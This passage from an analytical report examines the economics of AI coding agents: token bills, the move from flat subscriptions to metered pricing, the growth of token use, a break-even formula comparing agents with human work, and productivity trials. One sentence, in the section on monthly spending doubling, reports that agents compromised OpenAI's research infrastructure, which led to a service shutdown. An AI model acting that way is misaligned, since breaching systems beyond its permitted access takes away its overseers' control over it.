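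| Per agent | about $13,000 | about $3,000 |

The faster service therefore cost about 4.4 times as much. Turning it off would have saved 77%, rather than the 70% that The Next Web reports. A provider can answer faster by processing fewer requests at once, but each chip then serves fewer customers, so speed generally costs more. The premium may be worthwhile if a person is waiting for the answer, but it is harder to justify for an agent that checks code for security flaws overnight.

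Without the premium, Steinberger's price per token was ordinary, close to the $0.51 of the 50-round session and the $0.48 that Ramp's customers were paying on average for OpenAI's models in September. The bill was so large because his agents used so many tokens. Each agent made about 76,000 requests in the month, or one every 34 seconds, day and night, and the average request contained about 79,000 tokens, for a total of about 6 billion tokens per agent. The engineer whose Claude Code logs Vartziotis and colleagues analysed used nearly a billion in ten weeks, so each of Steinberger's agents used tokens about 14 times as fast.

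Steinberger works for OpenAI, which covered the bill as a research expense. Few companies would spend this much. Even without Fast Mode, the bill comes to about $100,000 per team member per month, whereas Ramp's top 1% of companies spend about $7,200 per employee.

The agents reviewed proposed code changes, removed duplicate bug reports, wrote fixes and watched for drops in performance. Asked about the return on investment, Steinberger said, "I'd say pretty high." The Next Web doesn't report how many fixes the project accepted, so the cost per finished task can't be calculated from the bill.

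### Why flat subscriptions gave way to metering

A flat subscription works for the vendor as long as most customers cost less to serve than they pay. How fast people read and type limits how much they can use a chatbot. An agent doesn't have that limit, and one customer can run many agents at once.

Suppose that 1,000 people pay $23 a month and that each costs the vendor $15 to serve, leaving the vendor $8,000. If three of them each start running an agent that costs $3,000 a month, the vendor loses about $1,000 a month. The $3,000 comes from Steinberger's bill at API prices, and the cost to the vendor may be lower. Heavy users gain the most from a flat fee, so a generous plan tends to attract them. Usage limits reduce the risk, but they also make the subscription less attractive.

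Anthropic stopped subscribers to its Pro and Max plans from using OpenClaw and other third-party agents because it had concluded that flat fees could not support thousands of API calls a day, according to The Next Web. OpenAI instead let OpenClaw users run agents through a ChatGPT subscription for $23 a month. Even without Fast Mode, an agent like one of Steinberger's would cost as much to run as about 130 of those subscribers pay.

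GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many developers store and share code, moved its Copilot assistant to metered pricing on 1 June, after announcing the change on 27 April (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*). It had previously counted "premium requests", so a short question and a long agent job could use up the same allowance. It replaced these requests with AI Credits (GitHub, 2026). Input, output and cached tokens all use up credits at the listed API rate for each model.

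The Decoder's *GitHub Copilot switches to token-based billing in June 2026* reports that subscription prices stayed the same, at $10 a month for Copilot Pro, $39 for Pro+, and $19 or $39 per user for organisations. Each plan included credits worth as much as the subscription, and customers on paid plans could buy more. Code completions, where the tool suggests the next few words or lines, did not use credits. Business customers received extra credits until August to ease the change.

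Little changed for people who mainly use completions, but a heavy user of agents could pay much more even though the plan's price had not risen. At Opus 5.5's list price, $10 of credits covers about six of the 50-round sessions, or only two sessions of 100 rounds.

Customers on metered pricing also pay for an agent's failed attempts. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September 2026 that she would like to charge business customers only for completed work instead of counting tokens. The provider would then bear the cost of failures, and would have to agree with the customer on what counts as completed.

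## How fast the use of agents is growing

One of the most detailed accounts of how quickly people adopt agents comes from OpenAI and covers only its own research staff. Figures for the wider market cover far more use, but most count only tokens, which can grow much faster than spending or useful work.

### OpenAI's own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the median researcher at the company used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Heavy users raised the average above the median, to at least $940 a day based on these two figures.

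OpenAI also added up the hours that its agents ran and converted them into eight-hour workdays. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent time. Before June the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. People run several agents at once. The venture capitalist Tunguz reads OpenAI's charts as showing that the typical researcher ran four in parallel, though OpenAI's figures for this are daily peaks and include subagents.

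"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The data cover most of their agent use, but not all, because the tools keep changing.

OpenAI reports several signs that output rose too. Researchers contributed code faster, and in August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the computing power available for experiments had also grown. Fewer people asked for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. Agents also succeeded more often between January and July, according to an AI classifier, on tasks where it could determine the outcome. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

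OpenAI warns that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret, and that research as a whole probably won't speed up by as much as these measures have risen. As agents take over some steps, the steps that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and slow down the rest of the work.

The document doesn't calculate a return on the spending, which would require a value for the research and a figure for what the agents cost OpenAI. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that API prices don't show what OpenAI pays to run its own models, and that running time doesn't measure useful research. Eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end still count as a full agent-workday.

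### A doubling every month

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this spending has recently been doubling roughly every month, "according to breakpoint fits".

When a quantity doubles at a steady pace, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. A breakpoint fit lets the line bend. In its simplest form, it uses one slope before a certain date and another after it, and chooses the date and slopes that best match the data:

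log₂ S(t) = a + b₁t, up to the breakpoint τ

log₂ S(t) = a + b₁τ + b₂(t − τ), after it

Here S is daily spending and t is time in months. After the breakpoint, spending doubles every 1/b₂ months, so a doubling every month means b₂ is about 1.

A single straight line would average the slow early months with the fast later ones. Allowing a bend separates them, but the last segment may be so short that one unusual event can determine its slope.

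Individual figures from the same data roughly agree with Epoch AI's result. The median was $14 a day in late March, according to Tunguz, so it grew some 40-fold in about four and a half months, doubling about every 26 days. The median for July was $162, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents*, so it nearly quadrupled by mid-August.

Willison guesses that a jump in late July came when the researchers got access to GPT-6 Astra. The jump also coincided with restrictions on training. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI says researchers found other uses for computing power the restrictions freed, but it doesn't say whether those uses included coding agents.

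Either event could raise spending once without making it grow faster afterwards. The monthly doubling can't last long, because after another year the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million of inference a day.

### Tokens processed worldwide

Google has published two series of token counts, one for all its services, including the AI summaries in its search engine, and one for only what customers process directly through its API. The table's last column converts the API figures to monthly totals. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.

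| Quarter | All services, per month | API, per minute | API, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 480 trillion (May) | | |
| Q3 2025 | 980 trillion (July) | 7 billion | 300 trillion |
| Q4 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion (October) | over 10 billion | 430 trillion |
| Q1 2026 | | 16 billion | 690 trillion |
| Q2 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion (May) | 22 billion | 950 trillion |
| Q3 2026 | | nearly 32 billion | 1.4 quadrillion |

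Token use across all Google services doubled in two months in 2025, then rose by only a third by October, which led Tunguz to ask, *Is Token Consumption Growth Slowing Down?* The next figure was 3.2 quadrillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as a year earlier, according to *Google's latest AI numbers are huge*. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that API volume grew about 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, including a 40% rise in that quarter.

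In the second quarter of 2026 the API handled roughly 30% as many tokens as all of Google's services together, so most of the tokens probably came from Google's own products. The API figures may also understate customer demand, because Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors that Google was still "supply constrained".

Pichai also reported that nearly 500 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. Peter Steinberger's team of three, with its 100 coding agents, would process a trillion in about 50 days.

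China's National Data Bureau put the country's use at 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, or more than 4 quadrillion a month, up from 100 billion a day in early 2024, according to CGTN (2026). CGTN also cites industry data that put Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, at over 120 trillion a day. Doubao alone would then account for about 86% of the national total, leaving little for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else, so the two figures probably don't count the same things.

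Estimates of worldwide use are even less reliable. CFA UK's *The State of the AI Economy*, a summary of a mid-2026 report by the research firm Exponential View, gives a figure of more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1 quadrillion a day. I/O Fund, an investment research site, estimates 300 to 370 trillion a day, around a third as much. Google and China together account for roughly 250 trillion a day, so I/O Fund's estimate would leave only 50 to 120 trillion for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the rest of the world. That seems low, but it isn't enough to confirm the larger estimate.

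OpenRouter publishes more frequent data. Its weekly volume was 27 trillion tokens in March 2026. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) found from OpenRouter's daily figures that weekly volume rose from 74 trillion to 124 trillion tokens in five weeks of August and September. In early December, the ten most used models alone processed 147 trillion tokens in a week, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

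These counts include both input and output. They leave out requests that users keep private and everything that customers send directly to a model's developer, according to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026). OpenRouter was also a fairly small part of the market when it started growing this fast. In late 2025 it processed just over 1 trillion tokens a day, according to the venture capital firm a16z, compared with about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API that October.

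None of these series separates agents from chatbots, search summaries or other software. They also don't show what share of companies' AI spending goes to agents. That share would be hard to work out even from bills, because one seat licence can cover both a quick question and a day of agent work.

### Why token counts mislead

A token count gives every token equal weight, even though an output token on Claude Fable 5.2 costs 200 times as much as a cached input token. Most of an agent's tokens are cached input.

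Rereading also makes token counts grow faster than the work. If every company ran as many sessions as before, but each session went from 50 rounds to 100, the token count would nearly quadruple.

Google's token total could rise because more searches produce an AI summary, even if the use of agents didn't grow. A thousand short summaries can contain as many tokens as one long coding session, so the total doesn't show which kind of use is growing.

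The mix of cheap and expensive models matters most on OpenRouter. Between the week of 5 January and the week of 16 November 2026, its paid token use grew 44-fold while spending grew 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). In the last four weeks of that period, token use rose 39% from the previous four weeks, but spending was flat. These figures exclude free models and customers who use their own API keys.

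The price fell partly because customers chose different models. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that Chinese open-source models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's use in March to more than half by the summer. Vercel, which runs a similar service, had a similar shift. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that in August 56% of Vercel's tokens went to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, and its average price per token fell by 23.2%.

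Selland sorted OpenRouter's volume by the list price of each model:

| Price per million tokens | Share of volume, by input price | Share of volume, by output price |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 | about 80% | 57% |
| $1 to $5 | about 17% | about 33% |
| $5 and above | 3.3% | 10.5% |

The expensive models' share of spending must be much larger than their share of tokens. If models priced under $1 per million input tokens charged an average of $0.20, their 80% of tokens would cost about as much as the 3.3% processed by models priced at $5 or more. In early December, for example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week and Claude Opus 5.5 processed 9.8 trillion. At the 50-round session's $0.51 per million, the Opus tokens would cost about $5 million. DeepSeek's would cost the same at just over 6 cents per million.

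Even this kind of sorting can mislead, because a price cut can move a model into a cheaper group. One vendor cut a model's price from $5 to $2.50 and then to $2, which moved 1.64 trillion tokens a week out of the most expensive group. That group's volume fell by 34%, which Selland at first took for a collapse in demand, but the tokens that moved exceeded the entire decline. With the model's price held at its old level, the group's volume rose by 2%.

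Spending is a better guide than tokens to how much customers value the service, but it also depends on price cuts. OpenRouter's measure of how strongly use responds to price was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to 16 November. At 1, a price cut leaves spending unchanged. Exponential View's worldwide estimate is similar to the last two figures. It implies that a 10% price cut raises use by 12–18%, which would raise spending by only 1–6%. Neither estimate proves that the price cuts caused the extra use.

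### Does OpenAI's usage predict everyone else's?

The measured series grew at very different rates:

| What was measured | Period | Growth | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median OpenAI researcher's use, at API prices | Late March to mid-August 2026 | about 40-fold | 0.9 months |
| OpenRouter, paid tokens | January to November 2026 | 44-fold | 1.9 months |
| OpenRouter, spending | January to November 2026 | 7.6-fold | 3.5 months |
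| Google, tokens across all services | May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.7-fold | 4.4 months |
| Google, API tokens | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |

OpenAI's researchers are well ahead of the market in their use of agents, and other companies may follow them after a delay. Other companies eventually get the same models, and much of the researchers' work, such as writing code and fixing infrastructure, resembles work at any software company. OpenAI encourages the comparison, and has repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays when arguing to customers that more capable models make more work worth doing.

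But the researchers are unusual in getting new models early and having large inference budgets. The Rundown AI thinks these advantages could help the leading laboratories stay ahead of other companies. Even within OpenAI, the researchers' agent use has grown faster than that of other teams.

Companies that pay the bill themselves behaved differently over the same summer. The top 1% of spenders among Ramp's customers cut back in August, while use at OpenAI rose sharply. These customers spent about $7,200 per employee per month, whereas the median OpenAI researcher's use in mid-August would come to about $12,600 over 21 working days. The two amounts are only roughly comparable, because Ramp's figure averages over all employees, including those who never use a coding agent.

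OpenAI's figures are therefore better evidence of how much inference skilled people can use when cost hardly limits them than of how much other companies will buy. This affects forecasts of data-centre load. In its article on a compute crunch, Epoch AI based one of its proxies for demand on token use at the largest technology companies, extrapolated to every software engineer in the world. That proxy is too high if engineers elsewhere have tighter budgets or work less suited to agents.

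## When an agent costs less than a person

An agent is worth using on a job if getting an acceptable result from it costs less than paying a person to do the work. The token bill is only part of the agent's cost, because somebody usually has to check its work, and some of it fails.

### The break-even formula

The calculation needs four quantities:

- c is the cost of the tokens for one attempt.
- r is the cost of a person's time to review that attempt.
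- p is the chance that the reviewer accepts it.
- H is what it would cost to have a person do the task without the agent.

Each attempt costs c + r, whether or not the reviewer accepts the result. The value of c has to be an average, because Bai and colleagues found that token use can differ up to 30-fold between runs of the same task.

Suppose that the company keeps trying until it gets an accepted result, at an expected cost of X. It pays c + r for the first attempt. With probability 1 − p that attempt fails and the company is back where it started, so X = c + r + (1 − p)X. Solving for X gives:

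cost of repeating = (c + r)/p

If the company instead tries once and gives the task to a person when the agent fails, the expected cost is:

cost of trying once = c + r + (1 − p)H

Repeating costs less than H when c + r is less than pH. Trying once costs less than H under exactly the same condition. Either way, the agent saves money when:

p > (c + r)/H

In this example, an agent uses $20 of tokens on a task, its work has a 60% chance of being accepted, and having a person do the task instead would cost $180. The table compares a $30 review with a $90 one.

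| | $30 review | $90 review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $50 | $110 |
| Break-even p | 28% | 61% |
| Repeating until accepted | $83 | $183 |
| Trying once, then using a person | $122 | $182 |
| Using a person from the start | $180 | $180 |

With the $90 review the agent loses money, although it is as capable as before and its tokens cost the same.

The formula counts token and review costs equally, but review often costs more. With the $90 review, halving the price of tokens lowers the cost of an accepted result from $183 to $167, while halving the review time lowers it to $108. Spending more on tokens can also save money. If the company falls back on a person after one failure, each percentage point added to p saves it $1.80, so a model that costs $20 more per attempt pays for itself if it raises acceptance from 60% to more than 71%.

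Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, introduced the simplest version of this calculation, which divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success and ignores review. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, added the cost of checking and the option of giving up. If q is the chance that the user tries again after a failure, the expected cost is:

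[c + r + (1 − q)(1 − p)H] / [1 − q(1 − p)]

Setting q to 1 gives the cost of repeating, and setting it to 0 gives the cost of trying once. Retrying more often makes the gain or loss larger, but it can't change whether it is a gain or a loss, because the break-even p is the same for every value of q.

Sturm and colleagues, several of whom work at BMW, applied this to questions about the carmaker's quality records. They assumed that a human answer costs $1 and a check costs 10 cents. A model with no access to the records cost $1.43 per answer, more than doing the work by hand. Letting the model look up relevant records first made each request more expensive, but the total cost was the lowest because people had fewer wrong answers to deal with.

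### How much of the cost is review

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives measured values for a wider range of work. The OpenAI benchmark consists of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal memo or preparing a spreadsheet. On average across the 220 tasks analysed, a professional took 404 minutes, worth $361, to do a task, and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, worth $86. The break-even p is therefore about 24%.

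The table converts the cost ratios into dollars. The win rate, which stands in for p, is how often an expert preferred the model's work to a professional's.

| Model | Win rate | Tokens per attempt | Trying once | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $401 | $681 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $341 | $296 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $319 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $306 | $221 |

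Once review and failures are included, using GPT-5 instead of a professional cuts costs by a factor of at most 1.6. The factor is 474 if we compare only GPT-5's 76 cents with the professional's $361. Even if tokens had been free, the cost of an accepted result would have fallen by less than 1%.

These models are old, and newer ones should win more often. A model's work can also be acceptable even when experts prefer a person's. When other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar". However, the tasks came with unusually complete instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened them.

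A company could try to save on review by having AI do that too. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. Maintainers merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI tools, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. Projects may leave their least important changes to AI reviewers, so the AI reviews may not have caused the gap. But for 12 of the 13 review tools, less than 60% of the feedback was useful on average.

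A more reliable agent could also reduce the need for review. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, notes that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. In the formula, every percentage point of p is worth the same $1.80 as long as someone checks every result. If p gets high enough that the company needs to check only a sample, r falls too.

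### When the assumptions fail

The formula for repeating assumes that the agent's chance of success stays the same however often it has already failed. In practice, there are some tasks the agent cannot do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

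Suppose the agent in the $50-per-attempt example has the same pattern and solves the mixed tasks half the time. Its overall success rate is then 50%, so trying it once before using a person costs $140 on average. Allowing a second attempt would lower the average cost to $120 if attempts were independent, but raises it to $150 with METR's pattern. Two thirds of the tasks the agent fails on the first attempt are ones it never solves, so a second attempt has only a 17% chance of success, below the 28% needed to break even.

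Retries can also work better than the formula assumes. Patwardhan and colleagues expect the win rate to rise after a failure, because the professional can adjust the instructions, and they expect later reviews to take less time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that letting models submit answers repeatedly improved their scores on all five of its main benchmarks, while the benefit of running several attempts in parallel depended strongly on the task.

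The formula also assumes that review catches every failure. With the $30 review, repeating saves $97 per accepted result. If one accepted result in 20 hides a fault that costs $2,000 to fix, the average loss is $100, which is more than the saving. Experts rated about 3% of the GPT-5 work that lost to a person's on GDPval as catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. People make costly mistakes too, so a fair comparison counts only the faults beyond those a person would make, and adds the cost of reviewing a person's work to H.

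Finally, the formula treats an accepted result from the agent as being as good as a person's. If the agent's result is worth $40 less, it replaces only $140 of value, and the break-even p in the example rises from 28% to 36%.

### What the formula leaves out

Setting up an agent can take a lot of work. *EULER* (2026) tested a system of agents for mathematical research and calculated its cost per verified result, including experts' time at $200 an hour. The figure excluded 552 person-hours of development, which would cost about $110,000 at that rate. A company that spent as much on set-up and saved $97 per accepted result would need more than 1,100 accepted results to recover the money. Maintenance adds to the cost, since instructions and checks written for one model may need changing for the next.

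Some defects appear only after the work has been accepted. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents, along with comparable human ones, from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects reverted, or undid, 6.1% of the changes made with OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate. Overall, the agents' code was also less likely than human code to contain signs of poor security, such as a password written into the program. Including later defects in a cost comparison could therefore favour an agent. But people may have given Codex easier work, and reverts don't capture code that is kept but hard to maintain.

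The formula leaves out the value of speed. A company might pay more than H for a repair that is ready tonight instead of next week. Review limits this advantage too. GPT-5 finished the GDPval tasks 90 times as fast as the professionals, but the process was only 1.4 times as fast once review and repeated attempts were included.

H is also the wrong comparison for work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and the value of the result should replace it. Suppose a report is worth $60 to a company that would never have paid someone $180 to write it. Getting it from an agent for $83 loses the company $23, even though the formula shows a saving of $97. If the agent's cost fell to $40, the company would gain $20 from a report that would otherwise not exist.

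### How length changes the comparison

A person's cost rises roughly in proportion to the length of a task, but an agent's token cost can rise faster because the agent rereads its growing context. Agents are also usually less likely to succeed at longer tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and declined steadily after that.

Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every two hours a task would take a person. If an attempt and its review together cost 28% of H, as with the $30 review, the agent saves money on tasks of up to about 3.7 hours. If they cost 61% of H, as with the $90 review, the limit is about 1.4 hours.

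*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) examines whether agents cost more per hour of human work as tasks get longer. METR had published a chart of each model's 50% time horizon at different levels of spending. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost.

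At their cheapest, the models cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), while the human engineers cost $120 an hour. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour as the length of task it could complete levelled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. Ord called this moderate evidence that the hourly cost was rising exponentially, which would mean that agents become able to do long tasks well before they can do them affordably.

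Ord warned that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates and might be several times too high. The method can also overstate the cost of a typical task, because it uses the most an agent may spend on any one task, and many tasks finish well below that limit. Raising the limit lengthens the horizon partly by letting the agent finish some very long tasks, so the calculation divides the budget for those tasks by a horizon shorter than they are.

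The costs in GDPval are far lower. GPT-5 cost 76 cents for a task that took a professional almost seven hours, which is about 11 cents per human hour, or 29 cents after allowing for failures. GDPval mostly asks for documents, while METR's tasks involve long sessions of programming, so the two can't be compared directly. Ord's analysis also covers only models that were state of the art at release, so it leaves out the later fall in costs that Epoch AI described in its reply.

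METR (2026) later compared agents with people on a single long project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that people need about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, to cut the training time by 1%. It then gave agents budgets of around $10,000 to improve on a recent record, and looked for the level of spending at which agents and people would achieve the same improvement.

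This crossing point, which METR calls the expenditure horizon, was between zero and about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the record by about 1% and 1.5% before progress slowed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Computer time for experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs, and tokens were a minor part, so c has to include the cost of experiments for tasks like this.

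A company can therefore use an agent for the cheap improvements to a project, then switch to a person when the next dollar would achieve more if spent on one. Where that point lies for current models is uncertain, because METR's test left out Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR has warned since May 2026 that its time horizons are unreliable above 16 hours.

### ACEM, an untested way to forecast the cost

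A company that wants to use the break-even formula has to estimate c and r before the work starts. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a method for software projects, the Agentic Cost Estimation Model. It adds three costs:

total cost = tokens + human oversight + infrastructure

For the token cost, the model starts with the tokens each step needs for its own content. It multiplies them by a revision factor, which covers retries, and a context factor, which covers the history that later steps have to reread:

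revision factor = 1 + (rejection rate × extra attempts per rejection)

context factor = 1 + α × (position of the step / number of steps)

The constant α sets how much the context grows. The cost of human oversight is the time spent reviewing work and fixing rejected work, multiplied by the reviewer's hourly cost.

El-Ramly works through two invented cases:

| | Simple form field | Complex feature |
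|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts accepted first time | 85% | 55% |
| Tokens | $0.38 | $35.48 |
| Human oversight | $6.51 | $117.50 |
| Tokens as a share of the total | 5.5% | 23.2% |

The share of tokens rises about fourfold, not by roughly an order of magnitude as El-Ramly says. Infrastructure is set to zero in both cases.

Nobody has tested ACEM on real projects, as El-Ramly says. The token prices are real, but the token counts, acceptance rates and review times are assumptions, so the two cases only demonstrate the arithmetic. Some of the assumptions look doubtful. For example, the complex case sets α at 0.5, so the growing context increases the tokens in any step by at most half, but in the 50-round session priced earlier, the last round reads almost 11 times as many tokens as the first.

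To use the full model, a company would have to measure at least three pilot tasks for each of 30 combinations of task type and difficulty, or 90 in all. It would have to repeat the measurements when it changed agents. El-Ramly suggests a shorter version with five to eight constants. The proposed tests would compare forecasts with the actual costs of projects that weren't used to calibrate the model, and check whether simpler methods do as well. Even an accurate ACEM would forecast only the cost of using the agent, so the company would still need an estimate of H.

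### Tokens, tasks or merged changes

Cost per token is the easiest measure to get, but it can fall while the work becomes more expensive. For example, extending the 50-round session on Opus 5.5 to 100 rounds lowers the cost per million tokens from $0.51 to about $0.36 but makes the session cost 2.6 times as much.

Cost per task corrects for this, but it depends on whether the company counts failed attempts and reviewers' time. In the example with the $30 review:

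| Measure | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | $20 | Failures and review |
| Tokens per accepted result | $33 | Review |
| Tokens and review per accepted result | $83 | Set-up and later defects |

For software, the accepted result is usually a merged pull request. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026) summarises an article that recommends dividing the total cost of AI-assisted development by the number of merged changes, while also tracking rework and defects. HPE produced the article and sells computers, so it has an interest in the article's other recommendation, that companies run routine work on their own machines.

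Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, has published figures for token cost alone. They cover 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026, according to WorkOS. The lowest-spending fifth of developers used about $3 of tokens and merged 11 pull requests per person, while the highest-spending fifth used $1,822 and merged 23. Jellyfish puts the cost per merged pull request at $0.28 for the first group and $89.32 for the second.

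The average doesn't show the cost of each additional change. The heavy users spent about $1,819 more and merged 12 more changes, or roughly $152 in tokens per additional change. That could still be a bargain if each change would have taken a developer a day. But the heavy users may have been more productive to begin with, or worked on larger changes, so the tokens may not explain the difference. The figures also leave out the cost of review, which can vary a lot. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's on average, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments.

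Merged changes also differ in size. A developer can halve the cost per change by splitting each one in two. Epoch AI tried to measure size in a study of the public code for Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. A company could divide its costs by those hours instead of by the number of changes, and compare the result with an engineer's hourly pay. It would need to check the estimates against real working times, since a model could overestimate the work behind long-winded code.

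## What studies of returns have found

The most reliable way to measure the return on AI is to choose at random who gets to use it. Few companies do this, so most studies compare people or businesses that chose to adopt AI with similar ones that didn't. They generally find that people produce more with AI. But the amount of code written increases much more than the amount of software released, and few studies measure the effect on profit.

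### Randomised trials of software work

In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task, and the developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Those models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

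METR (2026) has since reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 software projects. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

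METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled it out. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. Participants who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

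*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the data, estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The larger speed-up on those tasks supports METR's suspicion, since they are the kind people held back, but no reanalysis can include the tasks developers never submitted.

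A newer design avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, all participants tried to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes a model, or trains it further for a particular purpose. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

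The pilot measures how much one model improves on another, so it can't show what either is worth compared with no AI. The task also suits agents unusually well, because an agent can time the script after every change to see whether the change helped.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5, three days after people started using it. The ban lasted until 1 July. Because developers did not choose to lose access, the ban works as a natural experiment, in which an outside event takes the place of random assignment by a researcher.

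*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days, most of whom switched to Opus 4.8 during the ban. It compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The study used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other over the same dates, which removes anything that affected both groups equally.

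Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also studied 1,208 developers across five ordinary model upgrades in 2026. Their merge rate fell by 0.9 points after switching (interval −1.9 to +0.2). They merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than developers who didn't switch, but the interval runs from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

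The main weakness is that the merge rate could rise very little, because developers already merged 94.5% of their pull requests within a week before the upgrades. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of merges were by the person who proposed the change, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge in these projects therefore mostly means the developer decided to keep the change. The share of the group's pull requests that named Fable 5 also fell from 82% before the ban to 27% after it, which makes any effect harder to detect.

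Hua's result and METR's pilot result may both be right. METR compared Fable 5 with an older model and measured the quality of the result on a task with plenty of room for improvement. Hua's measures wouldn't capture a better design, a harder problem solved or time saved. Still, a company that pays more for the newest model can't assume that its developers will merge more changes.

### Output at companies that use agents

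The largest company-level study of coding agents comes from Microsoft, which offered its engineers Claude Code and its own Copilot CLI in early 2026. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, used company records on tens of thousands of engineers from January to April. They estimate that engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The gain lasted all four months, so it wasn't only initial enthusiasm. Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools in their code editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those tools.

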